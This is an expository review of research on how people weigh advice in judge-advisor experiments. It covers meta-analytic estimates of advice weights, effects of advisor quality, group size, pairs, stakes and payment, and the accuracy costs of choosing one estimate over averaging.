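The objection is weaker against an average over many judges. If two people swap roles, the formula gives one a best weight of w and the other 1 − w, whatever their errors and the correlation between them. When experimenters draw judges and advisors from the same population, every judge who should use 0.2 has a counterpart who should use 0.8. The best weights therefore average 0.5, and a group that averages 0.3 can't all be better informed than their advisors. Judges who have no idea whether they or their advisor is better informed should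 also use 0.5.

A subtler version survives this reply. Judges may know how sure they are of their own answer to a particular question but not how sure the advisor is. Suppose a judge's typical error is 5 coins on half of the jars and 20 on the other half, and the judge can tell which jars are which. The advisor's errors vary in the same way, but on different jars. The judge can't tell which jars those are, so has to use the advisor's average variance, (25 + 400)/2 = 212.5. The best weights on the advice are then 25/237.5 = 0.11 for the jars the judge finds easy and 400/612.5 = 0.65 for the others. Their mean is 0.38, although judge and advisor are equally accurate overall and the judge has made no mistake.

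A mean weight somewhat below 0.5 doesn't prove that people discount advice. How low the mean can go without discounting depends on how much a judge's knowledge varies between questions. If half of the questions are familiar, as here, it cannot fall below a third, even for a judge who knows those answers exactly. It can go lower if most questions are familiar and a few are hopeless. The slope of shift on distance is a better test, because trials with long distances affect it most, and distances are longer on the jars the judge knows least about. In this example the expected slope is exactly 0.5. When judges and advisors come from the same population, a slope well below 0.5 is therefore stronger evidence of discounting than a low mean.

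The same objection applies to groups. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) describes conditions under which weighting members by expertise beats a straight average, even if people recognise expertise imperfectly and the members' errors are biased or correlated. Weighting gets harder as the group grows, though, because a judge with twenty advisors has to estimate twenty weights instead of the single ratio needed for one advisor, and the errors in those weights add up. Bednarik and Schultze give this as the reason simple averages do well in large groups.

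Mannes and colleagues propose a compromise that uses expertise without weights, which is to rank people by past accuracy and take the plain average of the best few. They tested it on 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 participants, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. The average of the top three to six people consistently beat the single best person and did at least as well as the whole panel. A few people are enough because each additional person reduces the error by less. If everyone's errors have a variance of 100 and every pair of errors correlates at 0.3, the average of three people has a variance of 53, the average of six has 42, and the average of fifty has 31. Adding the other forty-four helps a little if they are as good as the first six, and can easily hurt if they are worse.

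## How strongly people discount advice, and what they know about the advisor

When judges and advisors come from the same population, the best weights on advice average 0.5, or somewhat less if judges can tell which questions they know well. To estimate the weights people actually use, Bailey and colleagues searched four databases in February 2020, asked researchers for unpublished data and collected 53 articles. Many experiments had several conditions, such as a novice advisor and an expert one, so the 129 datasets produced 346 mean weights. The pooled mean is 0.39, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.42.

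### How much the experiments differ

The interval is narrow because it describes the average of many experiments. Single experiments vary far more. In one, German students estimating calories gave advice a mean weight of 0.11. In another, German children with an average age of 4.7 gave it 0.75 when deciding how much to feed some animals.

Some variation is chance, since every experiment recruits different people. But Bailey and colleagues attribute only 0.16 per cent of the variance to sampling. The rest comes from real differences, with an estimated variance of 0.012 among conditions within a study and 0.015 among studies. Together these make a standard deviation of 0.16, so a new experiment of the same general kind could plausibly produce a mean weight anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.71. (Bailey and colleagues also report that 57 per cent of the variance lies within studies and 43 per cent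 between them. Their two variance estimates imply roughly the opposite, so they seem to have swapped the labels.)

### Why the average is higher than 0.3

Before Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, researchers usually said that people move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. In a second meta-analysis of 102 samples, *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio found a mean weight of 0.373, close to Bailey and colleagues' figure. But in the 37 samples from studies that did not manipulate the advice, the mean was 0.305, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.36. The older figure therefore seems about right for the plain experiment, in which a judge sees another person's estimate. Researchers who vary the advice often do so to find out what makes people take more of it, and their extra conditions raise the average.

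Expert advisors can't explain the whole gap, because Bailey and colleagues found a mean of 0.38 even for advisors with neutral descriptions. That mean includes questions without a correct answer, on which people take more advice. For neutral advisors and questions with a correct answer, the mean is 0.35, just inside Kausel and colleagues' interval. Scoring may explain some of the remaining gap, since setting negative weights to 0 raises a low mean.

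Publication bias may also have raised the average. To check for it, researchers plot each study's result against its standard error. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the mean, and a gap on one side suggests that some results were not published. Bailey and colleagues found such a gap on the low-weight side. Egger's test for asymmetry was significant (p = 0.012), and the trim-and-fill procedure added eight hypothetical studies on the low side to make the plot symmetrical.

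It isn't clear why low weights would go unpublished, since a paper showing that people ignore advice would be interesting. Perhaps the missing papers tested manipulations meant to increase advice taking and found no effect. Small studies may also differ from large ones in their tasks or participants, which would make the plot lopsided even if researchers had published everything.

### What judges know about the advisor

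Judges in these experiments usually know little about the advisor beyond a short description. Bailey and colleagues sorted the descriptions by whether they suggested that the advice was better or worse than the judge's own estimate. They counted novices as low quality, other participants as neutral, and both experts and averages of several people's estimates as high quality. The table gives the mean weights and the trim-and-fill estimates, which are not exactly comparable because the trim-and-fill estimates use one pooled figure per study.

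| Description of the advisor | Mean weight | After trim-and-fill | Interval after trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 to 0.47 |

The description of the advisor was the only feature that predicted the weight people gave advice across all 346 results once the model controlled for the other features. The size of its effect is less certain. Trim-and-fill, a correction for publication bias, cuts the difference in weight between neutral and high-quality advisors from 0.11 to 0.05, but the method is unreliable when true effects vary as much as they do across these studies, and Egger's test found no significant bias within any of the three groups.

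Bailey and colleagues conclude that judges do not distinguish between low-quality and neutral advisors. They connect this with Yaniv and Kleinberger's view that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A judge who worries more about bad advice than about missing good advice would treat a stranger much like a poor advisor. But in Bailey and colleagues' own model, judges gave low-quality advisors significantly less weight than neutral ones (p = 0.037). The difference is small and the evidence for it is weak, but the evidence that judges treat the two alike is also weak.

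### Whether 0.48 is high enough

A weight of 0.48 is almost right for an advisor who is as accurate as the judge, so Bailey and colleagues suggest that egocentric discounting may be less pervasive than the literature implies, though they add that a better advisor may deserve more than half. By their own coding, the advisors in this group appeared to be better than the judge, so 0.5 is too low a standard. If an advisor's typical error is half the judge's and their errors are independent, the advisor should get a weight of 0.8. A weight of 0.48 would make the variance of the combined estimate's error about 1.6 times the minimum.

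One reason for caution is that an experimenter can call anyone an expert, and a judge may reasonably doubt the label. Bailey and colleagues could establish whether the advice was accurate for only 35 per cent of their results, so they could not compare the weight judges gave the advice with the weight it deserved. Another reason is that judges may know which questions they can answer themselves, which lowers the best mean weight even when the advisor is better overall. The judge in the earlier example has a typical error of 5 coins on half of the jars and 20 on the others. If an advisor's typical error is always 10, the best weights on the advice are 0.2 for the easy jars and 0.8 for the hard ones, so a mean weight of 0.48 would be close to the best mean of 0.5.

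Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, used a standard that allows for such differences between questions. Their 89 participants watched moving dots for half a second, marked the direction in which some of the dots moved together, and rated their confidence that their answer was within 10 degrees of the true direction. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence and gave a final answer. Each participant had seven advisers, including one who was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and one who was 20 points less accurate. The standard was the best possible answer on each trial, which a Bayesian model calculated from the information the participant had, including both confidence ratings.

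Participants followed better advisers more, but they fell substantially short of the accuracy that the model showed was possible, and the shortfall was largest with the better advisers. In the first experiment they had to learn from feedback how good each adviser was. In the second, they also read a description of the adviser's abilities and their own, and still put too much weight on their own judgements. Not knowing how good the advice was therefore doesn't fully explain why they underused it. The task was very different from estimating calories or historical dates, and the results don't establish the right weight for Bailey and colleagues' experts. But they make it more likely that 0.48 is too low, especially for advice that averages several people's estimates.

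### The kind of question, incentives and the judge

With neutral advisors, people gave advice a weight of 0.55 when the quantity was subjective or uncertain, compared with 0.35 when there was a correct answer to look up. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people may think others' opinions help to settle what a subjective value is, may be less sure of their own answer, or may want to get along with the advisor. The subjective or uncertain category is broad, though. It includes both ratings, which never have a correct answer, and forecasts, which eventually get one. Weights differed even among forecasts. Three experiments on coffee sales had means between 0.51 and 0.68, while five on stock prices had means between 0.27 and 0.42, so something other than uncertainty must separate the two sets.

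Bailey and colleagues found that rewards for accuracy were related to the weight of advice when they analysed rewards alone, but not after they accounted for the kind of question and the description of the advisor. Rewards and objective questions tend to go together, because experimenters can easily reward accuracy only when there is a correct answer. Whether judges had to ask for the advice made no detectable difference, but fewer than 5 per cent of the studies gave them that choice.

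Participants' average age, the share of women and how individualistic their country was did not predict the weight given to advice either. These comparisons are between whole samples, so they can easily miss differences between individuals. Only two of the studies included anyone under 18, and only one included a group over 65. There are hints of a difference where researchers compared age groups directly. In a German study of people aged 10 to 20, the mean weight was 0.47 for the youngest and 0.21 for the oldest, although each year group had only 9 to 21 members. In an Australian study of rental prices, people with an average age of 72 gave advice a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for students.

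The evidence on gender is clearer. Kausel and colleagues compared men and women within 48 samples and found that men took less advice, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They attribute part of this difference to men's greater overconfidence. Data on individual participants from 40 studies indicate that it comes mainly from a larger share of men ignoring the advice completely. A difference this small would hardly show up when comparing samples that are 45 per cent female with samples that are 60 per cent female.

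### Several advisors

Bailey and colleagues found no effect of the number of advisors, but fewer than 6 per cent of their studies gave judges several pieces of advice, and they had already counted averages of several people as high-quality advice. Other experiments test the number directly. If the judge and all the advisors are equally accurate, and any two of them are equally likely to make the same mistakes, every estimate should count the same. The advice as a whole then deserves this weight:

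weight on all the advice = number of advisors / (number of advisors + 1)

This gives 0.5 for one advisor, 0.67 for two, 0.8 for four and 0.89 for eight.

Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, had 170 students estimate the dates of 24 historical events. Each student then saw two, four or eight estimates that the computer had drawn from a pool of 90. The errors in the table are averages, in years.

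| Advisors | Judges kept their own estimate | Initial error | Revised error | Error of plain average | Error of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 70.4 | 51.7 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| 4 | 39% | 69.6 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| 8 | 40% | 71.5 | 47.8 | 40.7 | 36.9 |

Advice cut the students' error by 27 per cent with two advisors and 33 per cent with eight. But the students used eight opinions much as they used two. They kept their own estimate about as often, although it was correct less than 5 per cent of the time, and they moved their estimates by 36 years on average with two advisors and 38 with four or eight. They could have gained more from the extra opinions, because the median of all the estimates was more accurate than their final estimates, by 6 years with two advisors and 11 with eight.

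Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) sum up this result in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, writing that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. In their first experiment, 34 students estimated the calories in various foods and then saw five other people's estimates. They kept their initial answer 52.5 per cent of the time. Their average error fell from 91 to 76 calories, about what they would have achieved by averaging two randomly chosen opinions. Averaging all six estimates would have cut it to 55.

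The exact total weight people give to advice is harder to determine. In a second experiment by Yaniv and Milyavsky, 75 students saw two artificial pieces of advice, one near their own estimate and one further away. The students gave their own estimate a weight of 0.71 and the advice 0.29, whereas equal weighting would have given the advice 0.67. The 0.29 exaggerates the discounting, because on half of the questions the two pieces of advice lay on opposite sides of the student's estimate. A student who moved towards the nearer one then moved away from the average of the two, and the formula counted this as extra weight on the student's own opinion. When both pieces of advice lay on the same side, their combined weight was 0.37 if they pointed away from the truth and 0.46 if they pointed towards it. A regression on all the questions gave 0.37 to the near advice and 0.16 to the far advice, or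 0.53 in total. All these totals are below 0.67, but they range from severe to fairly mild discounting.

### Averages and exact numbers

An experimenter can show people the average of several opinions instead of each opinion separately. In the four studies in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009), participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones and relied more on a group's judgement than on an individual's. But group size only modestly affected how far they revised their own judgements, and most of them gave the group too little weight.

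Fernandez-Duque (2019), in *Lay statistics and advice taking*, asked 172 people to guess the ages of ten faces. They then saw the same advice labelled either as one other participant's estimate or as the average of three. The mean weight on the advice was 0.35 for one advisor and 0.43 for three, whereas weighting every person's estimate equally would give 0.5 and 0.75. A repeat with general-knowledge questions produced 0.42 and 0.50. Participants also took a ten-question test of how well they understood averaging. On one question, 86 per cent correctly said that the average of three forecasts was likely to be closer to the truth than one forecast or the average of two. On another, they imagined guessing a tree's height at 150 feet when three friends' guesses averaged 190. Only 41 per cent chose the best answer, 180, which gives all four guesses equal weight. People who did well on the test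 were no more sensitive to the number of advisors than people who did badly.

It's reasonable for the weight people give advice to level off as groups grow. *Integration of individual and social information for decision-making in groups* describes research in which people conform more to larger groups, but only up to a point. Under equal weighting, a second advisor raises the ideal weight on advice by 0.17, but an eighth raises it by only 0.01. In these experiments, though, people's response levels off too early, since they barely distinguish one advisor from three.

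Judges follow an average more than they follow the separate estimates behind it. Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt, in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate* (2026), tested one explanation, that an average hides how much the advisors disagreed. In their first study, 280 participants saw either an average or the separate estimates, and half of each group also saw the range of the advisors' answers. Judges followed the average more, but the difference shrank when they could see the range. In the second study, 284 judges guessed the range after seeing an average, and their guesses were too narrow. Overestimating how much the advisors agree may help judges, since people usually give several advisors too little weight.

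An average may also persuade people because it looks more exact, and so more carefully worked out, than the guesses behind it. If three people guess 150, 160 and 181 coins, their average is 163.7. Psychologists use "precision" to mean how finely someone states a number, whereas statistical precision depends on how widely errors scatter. A person who says 163.7 can be wrong by 80 coins, even when another who says 160 is nearly always within 5. Averaging tends to increase both kinds of precision. The average of three independent and equally accurate estimates has three times the statistical precision of one.

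There is some evidence that people follow a single advisor's numerical advice more when it is more exact. In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Schultze and Loschelder (2020) tested the predictions that people would follow advice more as the figures became more exact and that absurdly exact figures would put them off. The 195 participants followed exact advice somewhat more and did not turn against the most exact figures. They also thought exact advice was of higher quality. This statistically accounted for its greater influence, but the experiment did not vary perceived quality, so it cannot establish that perceived quality was the cause. Bengelsdorf and colleagues included numerical exactness in a 2025 study that compares a single piece of advice with the average of three advisors.

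## How the judge's knowledge, uncertainty and stakes change the weight

The best weight on advice depends on how accurate the judge is compared with the advisor, so judges who know a lot about a question should move less towards the advice than judges who know little. Being unsure is a reason to move further only if the advisor is likely to be better informed. The size of the reward for a good answer shouldn't matter unless it makes someone try harder, because a reward doesn't otherwise make either estimate more accurate. In experiments, judges adjust for their own knowledge by roughly the right amount, although they give advice too little weight overall. The evidence on uncertainty is mixed, and there is little evidence on stakes.

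### Better- and worse-informed judges

Yaniv split the 30 students in the historical-dates experiment at the median accuracy of their initial answers. The better-informed half gave advice a mean weight of 0.20, and the less-informed half gave it 0.33. Advice cut the average error from 46 to 39 years in the better-informed half and from 66 to 51 years in the less-informed half. The reduction was about twice as large for the less-informed students, though this difference was not statistically significant.

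The advisors' errors averaged about 50 years. If all errors were independent and unbiased, weighting by precision would have the better-informed half give the advice a weight of 0.47 and the other half 0.64. Those weights differ by 0.17 and the actual weights differed by 0.13, so the students adjusted for their own knowledge by about the right amount. Sorting people by their initial errors also exaggerates the difference in knowledge, since some students in the top half were lucky, so the right gap is probably smaller than 0.17. But both groups gave the advice about 0.3 too little weight. The students seem to have judged their knowledge relative to one another more accurately than relative to a stranger.

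The students' low weights added little to their error, which is another example of the flat maximum. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each trial. These weights averaged 0.44, compared with the 0.27 that students gave. Adding 0.17 to the weight on every trial would have reduced the better-informed group's error by another year and the other group's by less than three.

Yaniv measured knowledge but did not vary it, so the two halves may have differed in other ways too. Harvey and Fischer avoided this problem in *Taking Advice* by giving people different amounts of training. Judges took more advice from advisors more experienced than themselves, and the amount depended on the size of the difference. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attribute to a reluctance to reject help completely. Taking a little advice from a novice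 can also be sensible, because an advisor whose typical error is three times the judge's still deserves a weight of 0.1 if their errors are independent.

### Knowledge and distance

In two further studies, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the judge's own estimate. In the second study, 48 students answered 24 questions. For each question, the computer sorted 120 estimates from earlier participants by their distance from the judge's answer, then showed the judge either the 24th nearest, as near advice, or one further down the list. The advice was 24, 50 or 94 years away on average. The third study, with 76 students, used artificial advice about 18, 43 or 72 years from the judge's own estimate. The table gives the mean weights and the average errors in years.

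| Study and group | Near | Intermediate | Far | Initial error | Revised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, better informed | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 35 | 33 |
| Second, worse informed | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 64 | 47 |
| Third, better informed | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 52 | 49 |
| Third, worse informed | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 81 | 79 |

In the second study, the better-informed students gave advice that was far from their own opinion about half the weight they gave to advice that was close to it. The other students did not give advice less weight as it got further from their opinion. Yaniv suggests that when there is a large disagreement, people who know a lot blame the advisor and people who know little blame themselves.

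A well-calibrated judge would do something similar. Suppose an advisor's typical error is 5 coins on half of the jars and 50 on the other half, and the judge can't tell which jars are which. A judge whose own typical error is always 5 should give a weight of 0.42 to advice that is 6 coins from their own estimate, but only 0.01 to advice that is 60 coins away, because an advisor that far off has almost certainly misjudged the jar. A judge whose typical error is 50 should give a weight of 0.79 to advice 6 coins away and 0.74 to advice 60 coins away, because the judge could easily be wrong. So the distance effect in Yaniv's second study isn't necessarily a bias.

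The weights in that study were also closer to the best weights. If the pool of advice was about as accurate as in the first study, the best weights were about 0.33 for the better-informed group and 0.62 for the others, and the actual weights, averaged over the three distances, were 0.26 and 0.49.

The third study can't show whether people weighted advice well. Only half of the artificial advice pointed towards the truth, so a judge who applied one fixed weight would have gained no accuracy on average. The students gave more weight to advice that pointed the right way. At the far distance, for example, the better-informed group gave such advice a weight of 0.27 and misleading advice 0.18. The students must have known something about the dates that their initial estimates had not captured.

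### Hard questions

People are usually less accurate on hard questions. If bad lighting in a photograph of the jar doubles both the judge's typical error and the advisor's, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the best weight. Judges should give advice more weight on hard questions only when the difficulty increases their own error by a larger factor than the advisor's.

Francesca Gino and Don Moore reported in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006; journal version 2007) that participants in two experiments gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. This happened whether the advice came automatically or they had to ask for it. One of the experiments had 61 participants, according to LeCompte's *How Investors Do (or Don't) Take Advice*.

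This result is no longer safe to rely on. Moore wrote in November 2024 that a replication had failed to confirm it, in an entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino record who collected the data. Moore believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. Moore never had access to the raw data and is unsure what to think about the paper's claims.

Better evidence comes from a paper on another question, *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019). Its three studies compared 194 individuals with 303 pairs. Students estimated percentages, such as the share of households that own pets, and quantities with no upper limit, such as the population of Hamburg. They rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that each answer was close to the truth, meaning within ten percentage points for percentages and within ten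 per cent for the other quantities.

In the first study, students who worked alone had a mean confidence of 2.70 on the percentage questions, and 2.32 and 2.25 on two sets of questions whose answers had no fixed limit. They gave advice weights of 0.34, 0.40 and 0.39 respectively, so people took a little more advice where they felt less sure. The confidence ratings are not strictly comparable, because ten percentage points and ten per cent are different margins. Judges and advisors came from the same population, so the best average weight was still about 0.5. The extra advice taking moved people towards that weight, but the average stayed below it on all three sets of questions.

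People also use somewhat more machine advice on harder tasks. In *Guided By AI* (2024), participants used 57 per cent of an AI system's suggestions on a hard data-exploration task and 50 per cent on an easy one, a significant but small difference. Few of the suggestions they accepted were irrelevant to the task (3 per cent in the hard group and 1.5 per cent in the easy one). The share of suggestions used is not a weight of advice, so these figures can't be compared with the others.

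Deciding whether to ask for advice is separate from deciding how far to follow it. Kämmer and colleagues describe field studies in which managers and entrepreneurs sought more advice when they faced greater uncertainty. They were right to, even if the best weight to give advice doesn't change. Advice helps more on hard questions because there is more error to remove. Averaging two independent estimates with typical errors of 10 coins reduces the variance by 50, while averaging two with typical errors of 20 coins reduces it by 200.

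### Stated confidence

If people know how accurate they are and act on that knowledge, their confidence should predict how much weight they give advice. In the pair experiments by Schultze and colleagues, it predicted this only weakly. For each extra point on the five-point confidence scale, judges gave advice 0.06 less weight in the first study, 0.01 less in the second and 0.04 less in the third. Across all three studies combined, the decrease was 0.03, which was not significantly different from zero.

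This is a very small adjustment. The judge in the earlier jar example, who can tell easy jars from hard ones, should give advice a weight of 0.11 on the easy jars and 0.65 on the hard ones. But that example compares one judge's answers to different questions, while Schultze and colleagues compared judges with each other, relating each judge's average confidence to the same judge's average weight. Some people tick higher numbers than others, and confidence may predict much more when researchers compare a single judge's answers. The 0.03 is evidence about differences between people, and only weak evidence about whether people use advice more on the questions that puzzle them.

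### Pairs as judges

Minson and Mueller (2012) found that two people who form an estimate together take less advice than one person does, and attributed this to the pairs' greater confidence. The pairs' initial estimates were not significantly more accurate than the individuals', and any small advantage disappeared after both had received advice. Minson and Mueller concluded that working together makes people too resistant to outside advice.

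Schultze and colleagues objected that a pair's estimate already contains two opinions. If the two partners and the adviser are equally accurate and independent, each opinion should count for a third, so a pair should give the advice a weight of 0.33, while an individual should give it 0.5. The pairs in Minson and Mueller's data had given advice about two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it, which matches this ratio. Minson and Mueller replied that their pairs' opinions were not independent, because the partners had started talking before either had written anything down, so the first number mentioned could have anchored the discussion.

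The three 2019 studies tested both arguments. In the second and third, some pairs started with a discussion and others wrote down separate estimates first. The table shows the mean weights of advice.

| Study | Individuals | Pairs, discussion only | Pairs, separate estimates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

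Pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did every time. On average, the pairs' weights were within 0.001 of two thirds of the individuals' weights. Pairs were also more confident, by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but this accounted for only about 10 per cent of the difference in weight. Schultze and colleagues propose that the rest comes from a belief that two people judge better than one.

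Whether the pairs were right to take less advice depends on why their estimates were no better, or only slightly better, than an individual's. Schultze and colleagues name two causes, anchoring and a bias that everyone shares, and treat both as reasons for a pair to take more advice than it does. They are right about anchoring, because if the second person just agrees with the first, the pair has the error of one person and the advice deserves a weight of 0.5. But a shared bias doesn't justify taking more advice. Suppose everybody underestimates the population of Hamburg by 300,000, plus or minus some random error. The bias remains in the final answer whatever weight the pair uses. The pair's random error still has half the variance of the advisor's, so the best weight is a third, as it would be without the bias. If the bias makes up most of the error, the pair may be hardly more accurate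 than an individual and still be right to take less advice.

Pairs who had written separate estimates first were more accurate. On the percentage questions, their answers were off by an average of 14.2 points across the three studies, compared with 15.3 for pairs who had only talked and 16.2 for individuals. The more accurate pairs should therefore have given advice less weight than the other pairs did, but the difference was only 0.02 in both studies and not significant. Pairs evidently don't notice how much accuracy they lose through discussion. Neither type of pair gave advice a weight as high as a third, the lowest that equal weighting could justify for two people, so pairs discounted advice much as individuals did.

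Schultze and colleagues turn the result into a formula for groups of any size:

weight on one advisor = 1 / (group size + 1) × (weight an individual would use / 0.5)

Under the formula, a group of five whose members would each give advice a weight of 0.3 on their own would give it 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.10. The evidence for the formula so far comes only from pairs, and larger groups can behave differently, for example because a majority can outvote a minority.

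Judges paid much less attention to how many people gave the advice. In the first study, half of the advice came from pairs, and judges gave it no more weight than advice from individuals. An individual judge who weighted everyone equally would give a pair's advice a weight of 0.67.

### Important decisions

Making a good answer ten times as valuable doesn't change the best weight to give advice, because the gains and losses from every possible weight also grow tenfold. Laboratory stakes are usually too small to show whether people keep the same weight when much more is at stake, so in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, Løhre and Halkjelsvik analysed *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), a Norwegian television game show in which a contestant can win up to 100,000 kroner (about 10,000 dollars).

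Contestants estimate things like how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. They win a round if they are closer to the truth than the average answer from viewers using an app. Three times in the game, a contestant can ask for a second estimate and then revise their own, once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio and once from the average of the app players in the contestant's home town. Across five seasons, 49 contestants made 382 estimates and received advice on 147 of them.

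The mean weight was 0.58, well above the 0.39 in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues. The difference can't safely be attributed to the money, because the contestants also appeared on television, talked with their advisors, faced questions that almost nobody could answer, and asked for the advice themselves. People who ask because they are unsure should give the advice more weight. The stakes rise each round, and contestants tended to ask for advice when more money was at stake. But the 49 contestants received 147 pieces of advice, exactly three each, so they seem to have used all their chances to ask. If so, the stakes could affect only when they asked.

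It is also unclear whether 0.58 is a good weight. The source of the advice made no detectable difference, although a home-town average can combine hundreds or thousands of guesses and so deserves nearly all the weight if the goal is accuracy. But a contestant has to beat the national average, and someone who adopts the home town's answer will usually end up close to the opponent's. Revised estimates were on average not much better than initial ones, and averaging would have helped very little. Contestants who had won more of their earlier rounds gave advice less weight. This is sensible if winning reflects skill, but much of a contestant's record must be luck after only a handful of rounds.

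Løhre and Halkjelsvik also discuss an experiment in which general practitioners estimated the probability that a patient had cancer and then saw an algorithm's estimate (Pálfi and colleagues, 2022). The doctors gave the algorithm a mean weight of 0.54. The high weight may reflect the importance of the subject, but the patients were fictional, so nobody's health was at stake. It may equally reflect the quality of the algorithm, which researchers had validated for cancer risk.

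### Pay for accuracy

Bailey and colleagues found no separate effect of rewards for accuracy, and the three studies of pairs allow a rough check because they offered different bonuses. Students could earn up to 30 euros in the first study, 3 in the second and 9 in the third, and those who worked alone gave advice weights of 0.36, 0.31 and 0.30. The weight was highest in the study with the highest bonus, but the questions changed too, and the weight did not rise when the maximum tripled from 3 to 9 euros. Several students in the first study also complained about watching a large bonus shrink with every mistake, so the 30-euro maximum probably felt like much less.

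Pay itself would not change how much weight a well-calibrated judge gives advice, but it could make the judge think harder before giving the initial estimate. The judge should then give advice less weight, unless the advisors had the same bonus and thought harder too.

### The price of advice

According to the British Psychological Society, Gino's *Do We Listen to Advice Just Because We Paid for It?* (2008) reported that students gave more weight to advice they had paid for than to free advice of the same quality, and more still when it was more expensive. Gino explained this by the sunk cost fallacy, in which people try to justify past spending by what they do next. Kämmer and colleagues add that participants asked for advice more often when it was free.

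Outside the laboratory, giving paid advice more weight can be reasonable. *Trust is a two way street*, citing Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004) among others, notes that people heed experts more than novices. Experts often charge more, so a high price can be a fair sign of quality. People who choose to buy advice are also likely to know they need it, and they should give it more weight. Neither reason applies when the judge knows that free and paid advice are equally good.

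Gino wrote the 2008 paper alone, and Many Co-Authors has no statement about its data. Because a replication of the work on task difficulty failed, the 2008 findings need an independent test before anyone builds on them.

A larger experiment found that money can have the opposite effect when it goes to the advisor. In Ronayne and Sgroi's *Ignoring Good Advice* (2018), 1,503 people completed tasks and then chose whether to submit their own score or that of a high-scoring advisor. About 25 per cent of the time, people submitted their own score when the advisor's was higher, which reduced their earnings. They were less likely to use advisors who were relatively highly paid, and ignored good advice more often when the advisor's advantage came from skill than when it came from luck. Ronayne and Sgroi attribute this to envy and the sunk cost fallacy. Participants could only choose one score or the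 other, so the experiment doesn't measure weight of advice. But it identifies mistakes more clearly than most judge–advisor experiments, because submitting the lower score is a mistake whatever people believe about precision.

### Shared responsibility

People may also take advice to share responsibility if they are wrong. Harvey and Fischer asked for judgements of varying importance and found that experienced judges could tell which were important. They name sharing responsibility as one of three reasons for taking advice, along with improving the judgement and not wanting to reject help. Yaniv cites research on accountants, who seek advice on complex audits partly to make their decisions easier to justify.

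A judge who must justify a decision to others can have good reason to move further towards advice than accuracy alone would warrant. An auditor who overrules a colleague and turns out to be wrong may lose a client, whereas one who followed the colleague can point to the consultation. A researcher who knows only the initial estimate, the advice and the final estimate would conclude that the auditor gave the advice too much weight, even though the auditor chose well. Yaniv's students typed their answers in private and didn't have to justify them to anyone, so this motive can hardly have raised the weight they gave to advice.

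## Whether people average, and what happens when advice is far from their own estimate

A mean weight of 0.3 on advice can come from a steady judge, who always moves 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or from a switching judge, who declines it on 70 per cent of questions and adopts it on the rest. Suppose the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, with independent errors that each have a variance of 100. The steady judge's revised estimates have a variance of 0.3² × 100 + 0.7² × 100 = 58. The switching judge's revised estimates still have a variance of 100, because each is just one person's estimate, so the advice has not made this judge more accurate.

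### What switching costs

As long as the judge's choice of weight has nothing to do with which estimate is closer to the truth, any mixture of weights on such estimates gives this variance:

variance of revised estimates = 50 + 200 × [(mean weight − 0.5)² + variance of the weights]

A judge who always took the midpoint would have an error variance of 50. A mean weight of 0.3 on the advice adds 200 × 0.04 = 8 for both judges. Switching adds another 200 × 0.21 = 42 for the second judge, whose weights have a variance of 0.21, and the resulting total of 100 is no better than ignoring the advice. Someone who ignores the advice on 40 per cent of questions and takes the midpoint on the rest also has a mean weight of 0.3, but an error variance of 70. The mean weight alone therefore can't show whether judges lose a little accuracy or gain nothing from the advice.

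Choosing works better if the judge can tell, question by question, which estimate is closer to the truth. With normally distributed errors, a judge who always picked the closer one would cut the variance to 36, less than averaging gives. But a judge would have to pick the closer estimate on about 89 per cent of questions just to match averaging, assuming large disagreements are no easier to settle than small ones.

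People may also choose one estimate instead of averaging because they want to be close to the truth as often as possible, even if some answers are then badly wrong. Suppose the judge and the advisor each have a typical error of 5 coins on half of the jars and 50 on the other half, independently, and neither knows which jars are which. If their estimates of one jar are 60 coins apart, there is about a one in three chance that only the judge's estimate is good, the same chance that only the advisor's is, and the same chance that both are poor. The midpoint then has a 7 per cent chance of being within 10 coins of the truth, against 37 per cent for either estimate, although its expected squared error is lower by almost half. An experiment that pays a bonus for landing near the truth may therefore encourage people to choose one estimate rather than average.

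### Three peaks

Soll and Larrick (2009) plotted how often each weight occurred in their experiments and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. They concluded that people mix strategies and often choose one estimate when averaging would be more accurate.

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* compares the size of the peaks across studies. Judges averaged on 17 to 25 per cent of trials in Soll and Larrick's data. In those data and three later data sets that Himmelstein reviewed, judges declined the advice on 25 to 60 per cent of trials and adopted it on 2 to 13 per cent. Love and colleagues put the peaks at 0 (declining) and 1 (adopting) in Soll and Larrick's data at around 10 per cent of answers each, which would make declining far less common.

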